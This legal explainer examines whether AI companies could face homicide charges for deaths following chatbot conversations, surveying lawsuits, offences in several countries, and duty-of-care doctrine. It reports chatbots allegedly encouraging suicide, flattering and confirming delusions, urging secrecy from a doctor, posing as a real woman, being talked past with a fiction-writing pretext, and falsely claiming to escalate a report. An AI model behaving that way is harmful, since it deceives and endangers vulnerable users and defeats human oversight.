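# Corporate criminal liability for deaths linked to conversational AI

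## Deaths after chatbot conversations and what a homicide charge against a company is

Corporate criminal liability is the principle that a company can itself commit a crime, separately from the people who work for it. In many countries it extends to homicide, which includes murder and manslaughter. In 2020, the Californian power company PG&E pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter (roughly, unintentional killing through serious carelessness) after its equipment started a wildfire. Corporate homicide cases usually involve something physical, such as a power line or a collapsing trench.

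Conversational AI raises the question of corporate homicide in an unusual form, because the company's product is conversation. People have died after long exchanges with chatbots, and in many of these cases the transcript survives. Some relatives have read the transcript and concluded that the chatbot contributed to the death. Even if they are right, the company behind the chatbot may not have committed a homicide offence, and deciding whether it has is the hardest part.

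### How a chatbot produces a reply, and who controls it

A chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Google's Gemini runs on a large language model. The model takes in the text of the conversation so far, calculates which word fragments are likely to come next, adds one, and repeats until the reply is complete. Nobody at the company writes the reply, and normally nobody there sees it before the user does.

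The company controls the systems that make some replies more likely than others. The developer, the company that builds the model and sets its main safeguards, trains it on a vast body of text and then on ratings of its answers, which teaches it to be polite and to refuse certain requests. The deployer, often the same company, offers the chatbot to users. It adds system instructions, a text that users do not usually see and that is placed before every conversation. These might assign the chatbot a character to play, or require it to give a crisis-line number whenever a user mentions suicide. Separate monitoring software can score messages for signs of self-harm or violence, and the company decides whether a high score leads to a blocked reply, a human review, a suspended account, or no action. Age rules determine who may use the service and with which settings. All of these count as safeguards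 when their purpose is to stop the chatbot contributing to harm.

OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. This is roughly what one would expect, because each reply depends on the text before it. After hundreds of messages in which a user despairs and the chatbot sympathises, the chatbot is likely to continue in the same way, and the training that favoured a crisis message has less effect. Training on people's ratings adds to the problem, since people tend to like replies that agree with them. Engineers call the resulting tendency to flatter and agree "sycophancy", and it features in nearly all the litigation.

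Developers also have a limited understanding of their own products. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wrote in 2025 that developers have "no idea, at a specific or precise level", why a model picks certain words over others. *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (National Law Review, 2026) cites the remark as a difficulty for product liability claims, which normally depend on showing that a design was faulty and that a safer one was feasible. A prosecutor would face a similar difficulty, and would probably focus on decisions people at the company made, such as how long to test a model before release or what to do when the monitoring software raised an alert, rather than on the model's individual sentences.

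### The reported deaths

The earliest case to attract wide attention was in Belgium. In March 2023 a man in his thirties who had become extremely anxious about climate change killed himself after six weeks of conversation with "Eliza", a chatbot on an app called Chai. According to his widow, who shared the logs with journalists, the chatbot encouraged his belief that he could give up his life in exchange for AI saving the planet, and once asked why, if he wanted to die, he had not done so sooner. Chai's founder acknowledged the death and said the company was working on the model's safety.

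Most of the American families likewise allege that a chatbot encouraged a suicide or supplied information for one. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI on that basis in August 2025. OpenAI answered in court that ChatGPT had not caused his death and had directed him more than 100 times to seek help (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide*, 2025).

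In other cases, plaintiffs allege that a chatbot reinforced a user's delusions. Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker in Connecticut, killed his mother and then himself in August 2025. Her estate alleges that ChatGPT had confirmed his paranoid beliefs about her, including that she was trying to poison him. According to Fortune (2025), the estate's suit was the first to tie a chatbot to a homicide rather than a suicide. It was also the first wrongful death suit over a chatbot to target Microsoft. The estate accuses Microsoft of approving the release of a more dangerous version of ChatGPT while knowing that OpenAI had cut safety testing short. Microsoft did not immediately respond to Fortune's request for comment.

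Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old woman with epilepsy, died in February 2026. Her parents claim that ChatGPT proposed an aggressive schedule for coming off her seizure medication and encouraged her to keep the plan from her doctor. They base this claim on a review of more than 270,000 logged messages, as the Malaysian broadcaster Astro Awani reported in *OpenAI berdepan saman baharu susulan kematian pengguna ChatGPT*.

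A chatbot can also lure a confused person into danger without mentioning death. In 2025, Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old who had begun to have episodes of confusion, exchanged romantic messages with "Big sis Billie", a Meta chatbot. It repeatedly told him it was a real woman and invited him to an address in New York. He fell while hurrying to catch the train and died of his injuries three days later.

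Some users have consulted a chatbot before killing another person. Tristan Roberts, an 18-year-old in north Wales, asked DeepSeek's chatbot about murder weapons before he killed his mother in October 2025. The chatbot refused at first, then answered after he said he was writing a book about serial killers. A court gave him a life sentence.

The February 2026 shooting at Tumbler Ridge in British Columbia, in which eight people died, belongs in the same category as the Roberts case, but the accusation against the company is different. According to a summary by the plaintiffs' law firm, Edelson PC (2026), the complaints allege that OpenAI's leadership overruled staff who wanted to alert the police to the future attacker's conversations. OpenAI acknowledges that it did not alert the police, and has said that the account's activity did not meet its threshold for a credible or imminent plan of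 serious harm.

To a criminal lawyer, these deaths differ strikingly in who took the final action that led to death, and with what aim. The Belgian man intended to die, but Wan and Wongbandue did not. Soelberg and Roberts each killed his mother, who had no part in his chatbot conversations. Homicide law treats these situations quite differently, so a single answer is unlikely to cover all "chatbot deaths".

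Many accounts of these deaths come from complaints, which lawyers write to win, so they may be one-sided. A court can check a damning quotation against the full chat log, and OpenAI argues in the Raine case that a full reading supports its side. But even a complete transcript cannot show whether the person would have lived without the chatbot. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users, some 1.2 million people, express suicidal thoughts or plans to it in a given week. In a group that large, some people will die by suicide whatever the chatbot writes, and some may be alive because of what it wrote.

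### How a criminal charge differs from a civil suit

A family that sues seeks compensation, and sometimes an order changing the product. It can settle or drop the case. A criminal prosecution is brought by the state. In the United States, a district attorney or an attorney general usually decides whether to prosecute. In England and Wales, no one may begin a prosecution for corporate manslaughter, the statutory offence of causing a death through grossly bad management, without the consent of the Director of Public Prosecutions. Relatives may press for a charge and give evidence, but they do not control the prosecution.

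The standard of proof is also higher in a criminal case. A civil claimant must show that each part of the claim is more likely true than not, while a prosecutor must prove each part of the offence beyond reasonable doubt. Courts don't ask jurors for percentages, but suppose a jury thought it about 70% likely that a user would still be alive if the conversations hadn't happened. That would be enough for the family to prove factual causation in a civil trial, but in a criminal trial the company would be entitled to an acquittal.

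Homicide offences also generally require much more fault than product liability or negligence claims. Strict product liability, one of the claims in the Californian suits against OpenAI, requires only a defect that caused the harm, not carelessness. An ordinary negligence claim requires a failure to take reasonable care. Some homicide offences require recklessness, which means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Others require only criminal negligence, which means failing to notice a risk that any reasonable person would have noticed, when the failure is serious enough to deserve punishment.

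A company that loses a civil case pays damages to the claimant and may have to change its product. A convicted company pays a fine to the state, may face court orders to correct its failings, and carries a criminal record. A company cannot be imprisoned, and individual executives can go to prison only if prosecutors charge them personally and prove the case against each of them.

To convict a defendant of homicide, the prosecution must prove conduct, fault and causation. Conduct is what the defendant did, or failed to do while under a legal duty to act, such as releasing a model or leaving an alert unanswered. Fault is the state of mind, or the degree of carelessness, that went with the conduct. Causation has two parts. Factual causation means the death would not have happened as and when it did without the defendant's conduct. Legal causation means the law treats the defendant as responsible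 for the death, which it sometimes does not do when another person's free choice comes between the conduct and the death. Even an extremely careless company is not guilty if the prosecution cannot prove that its carelessness killed someone. Because a company has no mind, the court also needs rules of attribution, which determine whose acts and knowledge count as the company's.

Civil and criminal liability are easy to confuse here because some of the civil complaints already contain the word "manslaughter". They rely on negligence per se, a doctrine that lets a claimant use the breach of a statute to establish negligence. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) gives a tally from the plaintiffs' court motion. Five of eight early suits against OpenAI claimed wrongful death, and four of those five alleged a violation of California's ban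 on deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide. One of the four, over the death of 23-year-old Zane Shamblin, also alleged a violation of the state's manslaughter statute. In *Shamblin v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*, Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group that represents Shamblin's parents, calls them the first plaintiffs to allege that OpenAI and its chief executive committed manslaughter. If the parents win on that theory, they will receive damages, but neither OpenAI nor Altman will be convicted of a crime.

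### Where matters stood in December 2026

The first American suit to produce an important ruling concerned Character.AI, a service on which users talk to invented or borrowed characters. Megan Garcia sued its owner, Character Technologies, and Google in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son Sewell Setzer died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let her product liability and wrongful death claims proceed, as the ABA Journal reported in *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides*. Character.AI would not comment on the litigation but pointed to a separate, more restricted model for users under 18. Google said it had never had a role in designing or managing Character.AI's technology. In January 2026 Character.AI and its founders settled with Garcia and with families in several other states on private terms. The settlement did not decide liability,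 so the case's lasting legal result is the ruling that such claims can get past the opening stage.

OpenAI now faces far more of these suits than anyone else. In February 2026 a California court brought twelve of them together before one judge in San Francisco. By late July there were about two dozen, and plaintiffs' lawyers told the judge to expect 50 or more (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). In August the judge appointed the lawyers who will lead for the plaintiffs (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). The litigation is still at an early stage, and Swift expects it to last for years.

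In October, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more claims, including one over the death of Mathias Habib, aged 15, and again listed manslaughter among the allegations. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* covers a November suit which alleges that ChatGPT drew up a plan for a North Carolina woman to murder her husband. In the Soelberg case, OpenAI argued that a federal suit over the deaths was too similar to one already before a state court. The federal judge disagreed and let both proceed, as Courthouse News reported in *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. None of the death cases had produced a reported trial verdict by early December 2026.

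State governments have also sued in the civil courts. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. That month, several other states were demanding information from the company about user safety, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026). Eight more attorneys general, from Arizona to West Virginia, filed coordinated suits on 14 October. According to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), the complaints mainly accuse OpenAI of misleading the public by claiming that its products were safe when they were not, and cite suicides and violence as examples of the harm. Kentucky is suing Character.AI over chatbots that allegedly advised users to cut, starve and kill themselves, as the Thai outlet Post Today reported in *รัฐเคนทักกีฟ้อง Character.AI กล่าวหาชี้นำเด็กทำร้ายตัวเอง* (2026). Because these are civil suits,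 they cannot end in a conviction, though an attorney general's name on a complaint can make them look like prosecutions.

As of early December 2026, there were no reports, from any country, of a prosecutor charging an AI company with a homicide offence. Where someone has consulted a chatbot and then killed another person, prosecutors have charged the user. Florida's attorney general has opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI over a shooting at Florida State University. He is also asking for a new law that would impose heavy fines and payments to victims on companies whose chatbots play a role in crimes, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes*. On 3 December 2026, 21 American prosecutors, including all five New York City district attorneys, wrote to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other companies about chatbots and gun violence and asked for meetings.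 They also wanted human review of high-risk conversations and the referral of serious threats to the police, among other measures, according to ABC News' *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026).

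## Choosing the offence and the country of prosecution

The offence charged in the first homicide case against a chatbot company would depend mostly on where the victim died. Murder is almost certainly unavailable. In England it requires an intention to kill or to cause really serious injury, and nobody seriously suggests that AI companies intend to kill their users. The realistic options are offences that punish reckless or grossly careless killing. The UK has one written specifically for organisations, but prosecutors elsewhere mostly have to use offences drafted with individuals in mind.

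### The United Kingdom

The UK offence, in force since 2008, is called corporate manslaughter in England, Wales and Northern Ireland and corporate homicide in Scotland. Under section 1 of the *Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007*, the prosecution must prove that:

- the defendant is a company or another kind of organisation to which the Act applies;
- it owed the dead person a duty of care under the ordinary law of negligence, arising from one of several listed activities;
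- the way it managed or organised its activities was a gross breach of that duty, meaning that its conduct fell far below what could reasonably be expected;
- senior management's part in running those activities was a substantial element in the breach;
- the breach caused the death.

The listed activities include the supply of goods or services, "whether for consideration or not", so the Act can apply to a company even if the user was on the free version of its chatbot.

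Before 2008, prosecutors had to charge companies with gross negligence manslaughter, a common-law offence. That meant finding one very senior person who was personally guilty and whose guilt could be treated as the company's, which was rarely possible in a large business. Parliament abolished the common-law offence for companies but kept it for individuals, who face up to life imprisonment. It also ruled out charging anyone as an accessory to corporate manslaughter.

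Most companies that make chatbots are American or Chinese, but the Act applies to any company "wherever incorporated", provided the victim suffered the fatal harm in the UK. The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which conducts most prosecutions in England and Wales, stresses in its guidance, *Corporate Manslaughter*, that the location of the breach is irrelevant. When Tristan Roberts killed his mother in north Wales after consulting DeepSeek's chatbot, the fatal harm occurred in the UK, so the territorial test would have been met even though DeepSeek is Chinese. (Whether DeepSeek owed his mother any duty is a much harder question.) Conversely, if a company in London built a chatbot with gross carelessness and a user died in California, there would be no corporate manslaughter case in England, just as a British holiday firm is not liable under the Act for a customer's death abroad.

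Jurisdiction doesn't guarantee that a foreign company will appear in court, however. Only people can be extradited, and a company with no British office or assets could ignore both the trial and the fine. Prosecutors might prefer to charge a British subsidiary, but the CPS guidance requires them to examine each company in a group separately. A London office that sells subscriptions may have had no say in how its parent trained the model or responded to alerts, so fault could be easiest to prove against an overseas parent that is hard to punish.

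The Director of Public Prosecutions must consent to a prosecution in England and Wales, but in practice any Crown Prosecutor can give that consent. The CPS's policy is that a charge will usually be appropriate if the evidence is clearly strong enough. Scotland has no consent step because the Lord Advocate brings all serious prosecutions there, according to the government's explanatory notes to the *Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007*.

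The Act sets no maximum fine. The Sentencing Council's *Corporate manslaughter* guideline gives a range of £180,000 to £20 million, depending on turnover and seriousness. For a company with a turnover above £50 million, the starting point is £7.5 million in the more serious category and £5 million in the other. Those figures are probably too low for the biggest AI companies. Judges could already go beyond the range when turnover very greatly exceeded £50 million. Since 1 June 2025, they have been expected to consider doing so, according to Pump Court's *Big fines may be getting bigger* (2025), a barrister's note. The original proposal for this change covered other safety offences, and the Council added corporate manslaughter after the Criminal Bar Association suggested it, according to the Council's *Miscellaneous amendments*.

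The court can also make a remedial order and a publicity order. A remedial order requires the company to correct the failing, and could perhaps require it to have a person review every conversation that the monitoring software flags as a suicide risk. The prosecution has to ask for the remedial order and propose its terms, after consulting whichever health and safety regulators it thinks appropriate. Few of those regulators are likely to know much about language models. Under the guideline, judges should normally impose a publicity order, which requires the company to announce its conviction, the details of the offence and the size of the fine, sometimes on its own website.

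Prosecutors often add a lesser charge under section 3 of the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, which requires employers to protect people outside their workforce from risks created by the business, so far as is reasonably practicable. Prosecutors need not prove that the failing caused a death or any other harm. Once they show that the company exposed people to a risk, the company must prove that it could not reasonably have done more.

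A recent hospital case shows how much the choice of offence can matter. In 2015 a 22-year-old woman detained on a psychiatric ward in east London took her own life there. Prosecutors charged the hospital's NHS trust with corporate manslaughter and, in the alternative, with the section 3 offence. After a trial of seven and a half months, the jury acquitted the trust of manslaughter and convicted it of the lesser offence (*R v Benjamin Aninakwa and NE London NHS Foundation Trust*, sentencing remarks, Judiciary of England and Wales, 2025). The court fined the trust more than £500,000 (Mann, *NHS trust fined £500k over death of mental health patient Alice Figueiredo*, 2025).

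So English prosecutors are willing to charge an organisation with manslaughter over a suicide. Juries don't give reasons, so the acquittal might reflect doubts about the gravity of the breach, the role of senior management or the cause of death, which the two sides had disputed at length. A manslaughter charge against a chatbot company looks even harder to prove, because the trust had far more control over its patient than any chatbot company has over a user. It had detained her, and its staff had recorded repeated attempts at self-harm. A charge under section 3 of the 1974 Act might be more realistic, though the Act has no equally clear rule for foreign companies, and a conviction would not mean that the company had killed anyone.

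### The United States

The United States has no general federal homicide offence, so prosecutors will nearly always have to use state law for a death that follows a chatbot conversation. The federal manslaughter statutes cover special settings such as federal land and ships. BP, for example, pleaded guilty in 2013 to eleven counts under a maritime statute after the Deepwater Horizon explosion.

Many states have borrowed from the Model Penal Code, a model statute that the American Law Institute published in 1962. Under the Code, causing a death recklessly is manslaughter, a second-degree felony, and causing one negligently is negligent homicide, a third-degree felony (H2O, *MPC Article 210 (Criminal Homicide)*). Both offences require a gross deviation from proper standards, but only recklessness requires awareness of the risk (UMKC School of Law, *Model Penal Code*). If a safety team had told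 executives that crisis messages tended to disappear in long conversations, and the executives had released the model anyway without good reason, that could be recklessness. If nobody had thought to test long conversations, a prosecutor could allege at most negligence.

The Code also classes a reckless killing as murder if it shows extreme indifference to human life. A jury seems very unlikely to find such indifference in a company that had installed safeguards, even poor ones.

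State homicide laws depart from the Model Penal Code in ways that could decide a case. New York follows the Code fairly closely, with separate offences for reckless and criminally negligent killing. California has a single offence of involuntary manslaughter, for which criminal negligence is enough. Florida, whose attorney general is investigating OpenAI, punishes killing by "culpable negligence", which its courts have treated as close to recklessness.

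Legal experts interviewed for The Star's *Can ChatGPT be charged in a murder?* (2026) thought a charge would most plausibly rest on negligence or recklessness. According to the article, such charges are often misdemeanours. Some lesser offences are, but manslaughter is a felony in Florida, and the Model Penal Code classes both manslaughter and negligent homicide as felonies. One of the experts, the law professor Matthew Tokson, thought a conviction would be difficult in practice without internal documents showing that the company had recognised the risk and not taken it seriously enough.

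State borders are less of an obstacle than national ones. Under the Code, a state may prosecute if the defendant's conduct or the death took place there. Texas could therefore charge a Californian company over a death in Texas. California may be the most natural place for a first case, since OpenAI has its headquarters there, some of the people who died lived there, and prosecutors there would not have to prove recklessness.

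American courts disagreed for most of the twentieth century about whether a corporation could commit homicide, as Harlow (2011) recounts in *Corporate Criminal Liability for Homicide*. In 1904 a federal court allowed a manslaughter charge against a shipowner after a steamship disaster killed hundreds. Five years later New York's highest court threw out a similar charge against a utility company, because the state's statute defined homicide as the killing of one human being by the act of "another", which the judges took to mean another human being. In the 1960s and 1970s legislatures began to rewrite their codes so that "person" included a corporation, often with the qualification "where appropriate". Most courts that considered the new wording accepted that it was appropriate to apply it to homicide. A New York judge explained in 1974 that a corporation could commit a homicide, even though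 it could not be the victim of one.

According to Harlow, the federal government and at least fifteen states, including California, New York and Texas, had prosecuted corporations for manslaughter or negligent homicide by 2011. Whether a corporation can be charged with homicide is largely settled in those states, though Harlow also found that the reported cases were skewed towards small businesses. Florida was not on the list, and its manslaughter statute still refers to the culpable negligence "of another". Prosecutors there did charge an aircraft maintenance company, SabreTech, with manslaughter after a 1996 air crash, but dropped those charges in a plea agreement. A company charged in Florida today would probably revive the old New York argument that "another" means another human being, which excludes corporations.

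### Canada and Australia

Canadian prosecutors would probably charge criminal negligence causing death, which applies to both individuals and organisations. The offence requires an act, or a failure to perform a legal duty, that shows "wanton or reckless disregard" for other people's lives or safety. Despite the word "reckless", prosecutors need not prove that the defendant was aware of the risk. They must show instead that the conduct was a marked and substantial departure from what a reasonable person would have done. For an organisation, they can add together the conduct of several employees, but must also prove that a senior officer was seriously at fault. There is no maximum fine. The builder Metron Construction pleaded guilty after four workers fell to their deaths from a suspended platform in Toronto in 2009, and an appeal court raised its fine from C$200,000 to C$750,000.

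The distinction between acts and omissions would matter a great deal in a prosecution over the Tumbler Ridge shooting. The deaths occurred in British Columbia, which probably gives Canada the "real and substantial link" that its courts require before trying an offence committed partly abroad. But the main allegation against OpenAI is that it failed to alert the police, and an omission can be an offence only if the law already imposed a duty to act. The Criminal Code requires anyone who directs another person's work to take reasonable steps to prevent that work from injuring the person or anyone else. A prosecutor could argue that this duty covers managers who supervise the review of flagged accounts. That argument seems weak, because the danger came from the attacker and not from the reviewers' work.

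In Australia, homicide is mainly a matter for the states and territories. The federal Criminal Code has unusually broad rules for holding companies responsible, but its homicide offences cover only special situations, such as the killing of Australians overseas. A state prosecutor could charge a company with manslaughter by criminal negligence, but would have to prove that its conduct fell very far short of reasonable care and carried a high risk of death or serious injury. Companies are rarely convicted of this offence. Denbo, a construction firm convicted in Victoria in 1994, went into liquidation and never paid its A$120,000 fine.

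Partly because of such results, Australian parliaments have created a separate offence of industrial manslaughter, and by late 2024 every state and territory had one. These offences usually depend on the breach of a duty in work safety law. Queensland's original version protected only workers, but most others extend to members of the public, so a consumer's death is not automatically excluded. Under the model law that most of the country has adopted, however, a business must protect the public from risks arising "from work carried out" as part of the business. A company could argue that a reply generated months after the engineers finished the model is the operation of a product and not anyone's work. Prosecutors might answer that testing a model and reviewing alerts are work, and that the risk came from doing them badly. The law has separate duties for people who design equipment, but they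 concern equipment for use in a workplace rather than in a teenager's bedroom.

| Offence | Fault required | Link with the place of trial | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK: corporate manslaughter | Gross breach of duty, with senior management a substantial element | Fatal harm suffered in the UK | Unlimited fine, remedial order, publicity order |
| England and Wales: gross negligence manslaughter | Gross breach of duty with a serious and obvious risk of death | Potentially wider than for the corporate offence | Individuals only: up to life imprisonment |
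| US (Model Penal Code): manslaughter | Recklessness | Conduct or death in the state | For a company, a fine set by state law |
| US (Model Penal Code): negligent homicide | Criminal negligence | Conduct or death in the state | For a company, a fine set by state law |
| Canada: criminal negligence causing death | Wanton or reckless disregard for life or safety | Real and substantial link with Canada | For a company, a fine with no maximum |
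| Australian states: manslaughter by negligence | Very great falling short of reasonable care, with a high risk of death or serious injury | Varies; an effect in the state is enough in New South Wales | For a company, a fine |
| Australia: industrial manslaughter | Usually negligence or recklessness in breaching a work safety duty | Varies | For a company, a fine; the federal maximum was A$18 million in 2024 |

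### Ford, Pacific Gas and Electric, and Uber

Homicide charges against large companies are so rare that lawyers tend to return to the same few cases. In some respects, the closest to a chatbot case is the prosecution of Ford over its Pinto. In August 1978, a van hit a Pinto from behind on an Indiana highway. The car caught fire, and the three teenagers in it died. A grand jury indicted Ford for reckless homicide, on the theory that the company had known the Pinto's fuel tank was dangerous. Ford objected that the offence did not apply to it. Harlow notes that the judge let the case go ahead because he thought Ford had had sufficient notice that it did.

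At trial, Ford could not be convicted merely for designing the car badly, because Indiana had revised its criminal code after Ford built it. Prosecutors had to show that Ford had recklessly failed to warn owners or repair their cars during the 41 days between 1 July 1978, when the relevant law took effect, and the crash. The judge excluded many of the internal documents that had made the case famous. Ford had announced a recall in June and argued that it was moving as fast as it could. In March 1980 the jury acquitted Ford, which had faced a maximum fine of $30,000.

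The indictment is useful to a prosecutor today because it concerned a consumer product and decisions made far from the scene of the death. The acquittal is of limited help to AI companies because it depended so heavily on those 41 days. Six weeks is a short time to recall more than a million cars, but a company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can change it for every user in an afternoon, so a jury might be much less forgiving of the same delay. The Pinto case does differ from a suicide linked to a chatbot, since the car's passengers were victims of a collision and had not chosen to die.

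The case of Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) is the best evidence that a very large company can be guilty of homicide in California. In November 2018 a worn hook broke on a nearly century-old PG&E transmission tower and dropped a live power line. The resulting Camp Fire destroyed most of the town of Paradise. In June 2020 the company pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter and one of unlawfully causing a fire. No executive faced charges, and the court imposed the maximum fine on the company, about $3.5 million, or roughly $40,000 per death.

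PG&E's guilty plea is of limited value as a guide because the company gave up the chance to contest causation, so no appeal court examined how far a company's responsibility extends. The causal chain was also physical, running from a broken hook to a spark to a fire, with no human decision in between. PG&E pleaded guilty to 84 counts of manslaughter, but the official death toll was 85. The death left out was reportedly that of a man who took his own life as the fire approached. If so, prosecutors chose not to charge PG&E over a suicide even though their case against the company was extremely strong.

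Prosecutors declined to charge Uber over a death involving its software. In March 2018 one of the company's automated test cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she wheeled a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A year later the Yavapai County Attorney, who had taken over the case from a colleague with a conflict of interest, announced that she had found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. She did not publish detailed reasons. An Arizona appeal court had upheld a sewage company's conviction for negligent homicide in 2010, so Uber's status as a corporation was probably not the obstacle. Federal accident investigators later found corporate failings too, criticising Uber's risk assessment and its supervision of the people who sat behind the wheel during tests.

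One of those people, Rafaela Vasquez, was in the driver's seat that night, and prosecutors alleged that she had been streaming a television show. They charged her with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years' probation. One county attorney's decision doesn't bind other prosecutors, but it suggests how readily they can blame the person nearest to the death. A chatbot has no safety driver, so after a killing like the one in north Wales, that person is the user, whom prosecutors can charge. When the user has died by suicide, any homicide charge would have to be against the company or someone who worked there.

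## Duty of care, foreseeability and gross breach

To prove corporate manslaughter, prosecutors must show that the company owed the person who died a duty of care and committed a gross breach of it. Both questions depend partly on foreseeability, meaning how clearly the death could have been predicted.

### Whether the company owed a duty

The 2007 Act applies only to duties of care that already exist in the law of negligence and arise from one of the listed activities. A chatbot company's duties would probably fall within that list, which includes duties owed "in connection with" the supply of goods or services. The explanatory notes to the *Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007* give the examples of a retailer's duty to sell safe products and a transport company's duty to its passengers.

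In American civil suits, it matters a good deal whether a chatbot is a product or a service. Ayanian points out in *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* that American courts have typically treated software as a service, which could defeat claims of strict product liability. A British prosecutor can ignore the distinction because the Act covers both, whether or not the user paid.

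The harder question is whether negligence law recognises a duty at all. In a corporate manslaughter trial, the judge decides this, making any necessary findings of fact. When an individual is tried for gross negligence manslaughter, the jury decides whether the facts establish a duty. A company would almost certainly ask the judge to end the case at this point. The judge's reasons would be useful to other companies and prosecutors even if the trial went no further.

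A company that sells kettles must take care not to electrocute its customers. A court would probably accept a similar duty where a chatbot gives dangerously wrong information to a user who wants to live, which is roughly what Bowen Wan's parents allege about her seizure medication. Suicide is different because English judges are reluctant to hold one person responsible for what another adult deliberately does to himself, or to punish a failure to help. Someone who sees a stranger about to jump from a bridge and walks on commits no offence. The CPS's *Gross Negligence Manslaughter* guidance states that an omission cannot amount to manslaughter unless a duty to act already existed.

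The main exceptions involve control over the person at risk. In *Reeves v Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis* (1999), the House of Lords held the police liable for the suicide of a prisoner in their cells, although doctors had found no mental illness. The judges stressed how unusual such a duty was. A chatbot company, unlike the police or the London hospital trust, cannot detain users, remove dangerous objects or be sure who is typing.

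Prosecutors would therefore try to present the company's conduct as an act. The Belgian widow said that the chatbot "Eliza" asked her despairing husband why he had not killed himself sooner. A company whose chatbot does this is unlike a passer-by on a bridge, because it built the system, put it in front of the man and kept it running. On this view, the company has the familiar duty not to make a customer's situation worse. The argument is much weaker if the chatbot let him talk, gave him the number of a crisis line several times and did nothing to encourage him.

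Negligence law also sometimes imposes a duty to help on a defendant who has discouraged others from helping. The UK Supreme Court accepted this principle in *Tindall v Chief Constable of Thames Valley Police* (2024), though the claimant lost. The principle could matter a great deal here because several families, including Wan's, allege that a chatbot encouraged secrecy.

A false promise of help might have the same effect. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) analysed more than a million words of conversation between ChatGPT and Allan Brooks, a man who came to believe that the fate of the world depended on him. When Brooks realised what had happened and asked for a report to OpenAI, ChatGPT falsely told him that it was escalating the conversation for internal review. Brooks survived, but a suicidal user who believed a similar promise might wait for help that nobody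 had been asked to give.

A related duty comes from *R v Evans* (2009), in which a woman supplied heroin to her 16-year-old half-sister and then failed to get help when the girl showed signs of an overdose. The Court of Appeal held that someone who has contributed to a situation that they know, or ought to know, has become life-threatening must normally take reasonable steps to save the other person's life. Under this rule, a company whose chatbot had deepened a user's despair could have a duty to respond properly once the danger was apparent.

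If none of these analogies fits, the judge has to decide whether to recognise a new duty. Judges usually consider whether harm was foreseeable, whether the parties had a sufficiently close relationship, and whether a duty would be fair. Some users are close to the chatbot. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who confided her suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend. Only someone at OpenAI could have acted on those thoughts. The company could reply that it never agreed to be anyone's therapist, and that a duty might lead it to refuse all discussion of suicide, which would harm users who find such conversations helpful.

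The Supreme Court of California accepted an argument of this sort in *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988). It held that a church's pastoral counsellors had no duty to refer a suicidal young man to a psychiatrist, partly because such a duty might discourage people from offering counselling. But in the court's view of the evidence, the counsellors had not encouraged him to die. *Nally* would therefore be more helpful to a company whose chatbot did too little to help a user than to one whose chatbot did harm.

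A duty to people who never used the chatbot is even harder to establish. Negligence law does not usually require anyone to protect a stranger from a third person's crime. In *Palmer v Tees Health Authority* (1999), the Court of Appeal held that a health authority owed no duty to a child murdered by one of its former patients, because nobody could have identified her in advance as the victim. Stein-Erik Soelberg's mother was identifiable, because he had allegedly discussed his suspicions of her with ChatGPT at length. California's courts have required therapists to protect identifiable victims since *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), but applying a therapist's duty to a software company would be a considerable step.

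A company might also argue that a person who chose to die had accepted the risk, either by that choice or by agreeing to its terms of service. Section 2(6) of the *Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007* largely blocks this argument by requiring the judge to disregard any common-law rule that prevents a duty from arising because of the victim's "acceptance of a risk of harm". But section 2(6) does not create a duty where there is another reason to deny one, such as the rule on omissions. It also does not prevent the company from arguing that the user's own choice caused the death.

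The user's behaviour can also affect how serious the breach looks. Under the CPS guidance on individual defendants, the dead person's conduct is not a defence in itself but is relevant to the defendant's culpability. Jurors might have some sympathy for a company if a suicidal user got past its safeguards by claiming to be writing a novel, but probably less if its staff had known for a year that the trick worked.

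### What an individual must foresee

An executive or engineer charged with gross negligence manslaughter has more protection than the company does, because the prosecution must prove that a reasonable person in the same position would have foreseen a serious and obvious risk of death. This requirement developed mainly in medical cases. In *Adomako* (1994), an anaesthetist failed to notice for several minutes that a patient's breathing tube had come loose. The House of Lords upheld his conviction and held that the jury must decide whether his conduct, "having regard to the risk of death involved", was bad enough to be a crime. In *Misra* (2004), two junior doctors missed a fatal infection after knee surgery, and the Court of Appeal confirmed that the risk must be one of death, not just serious injury.

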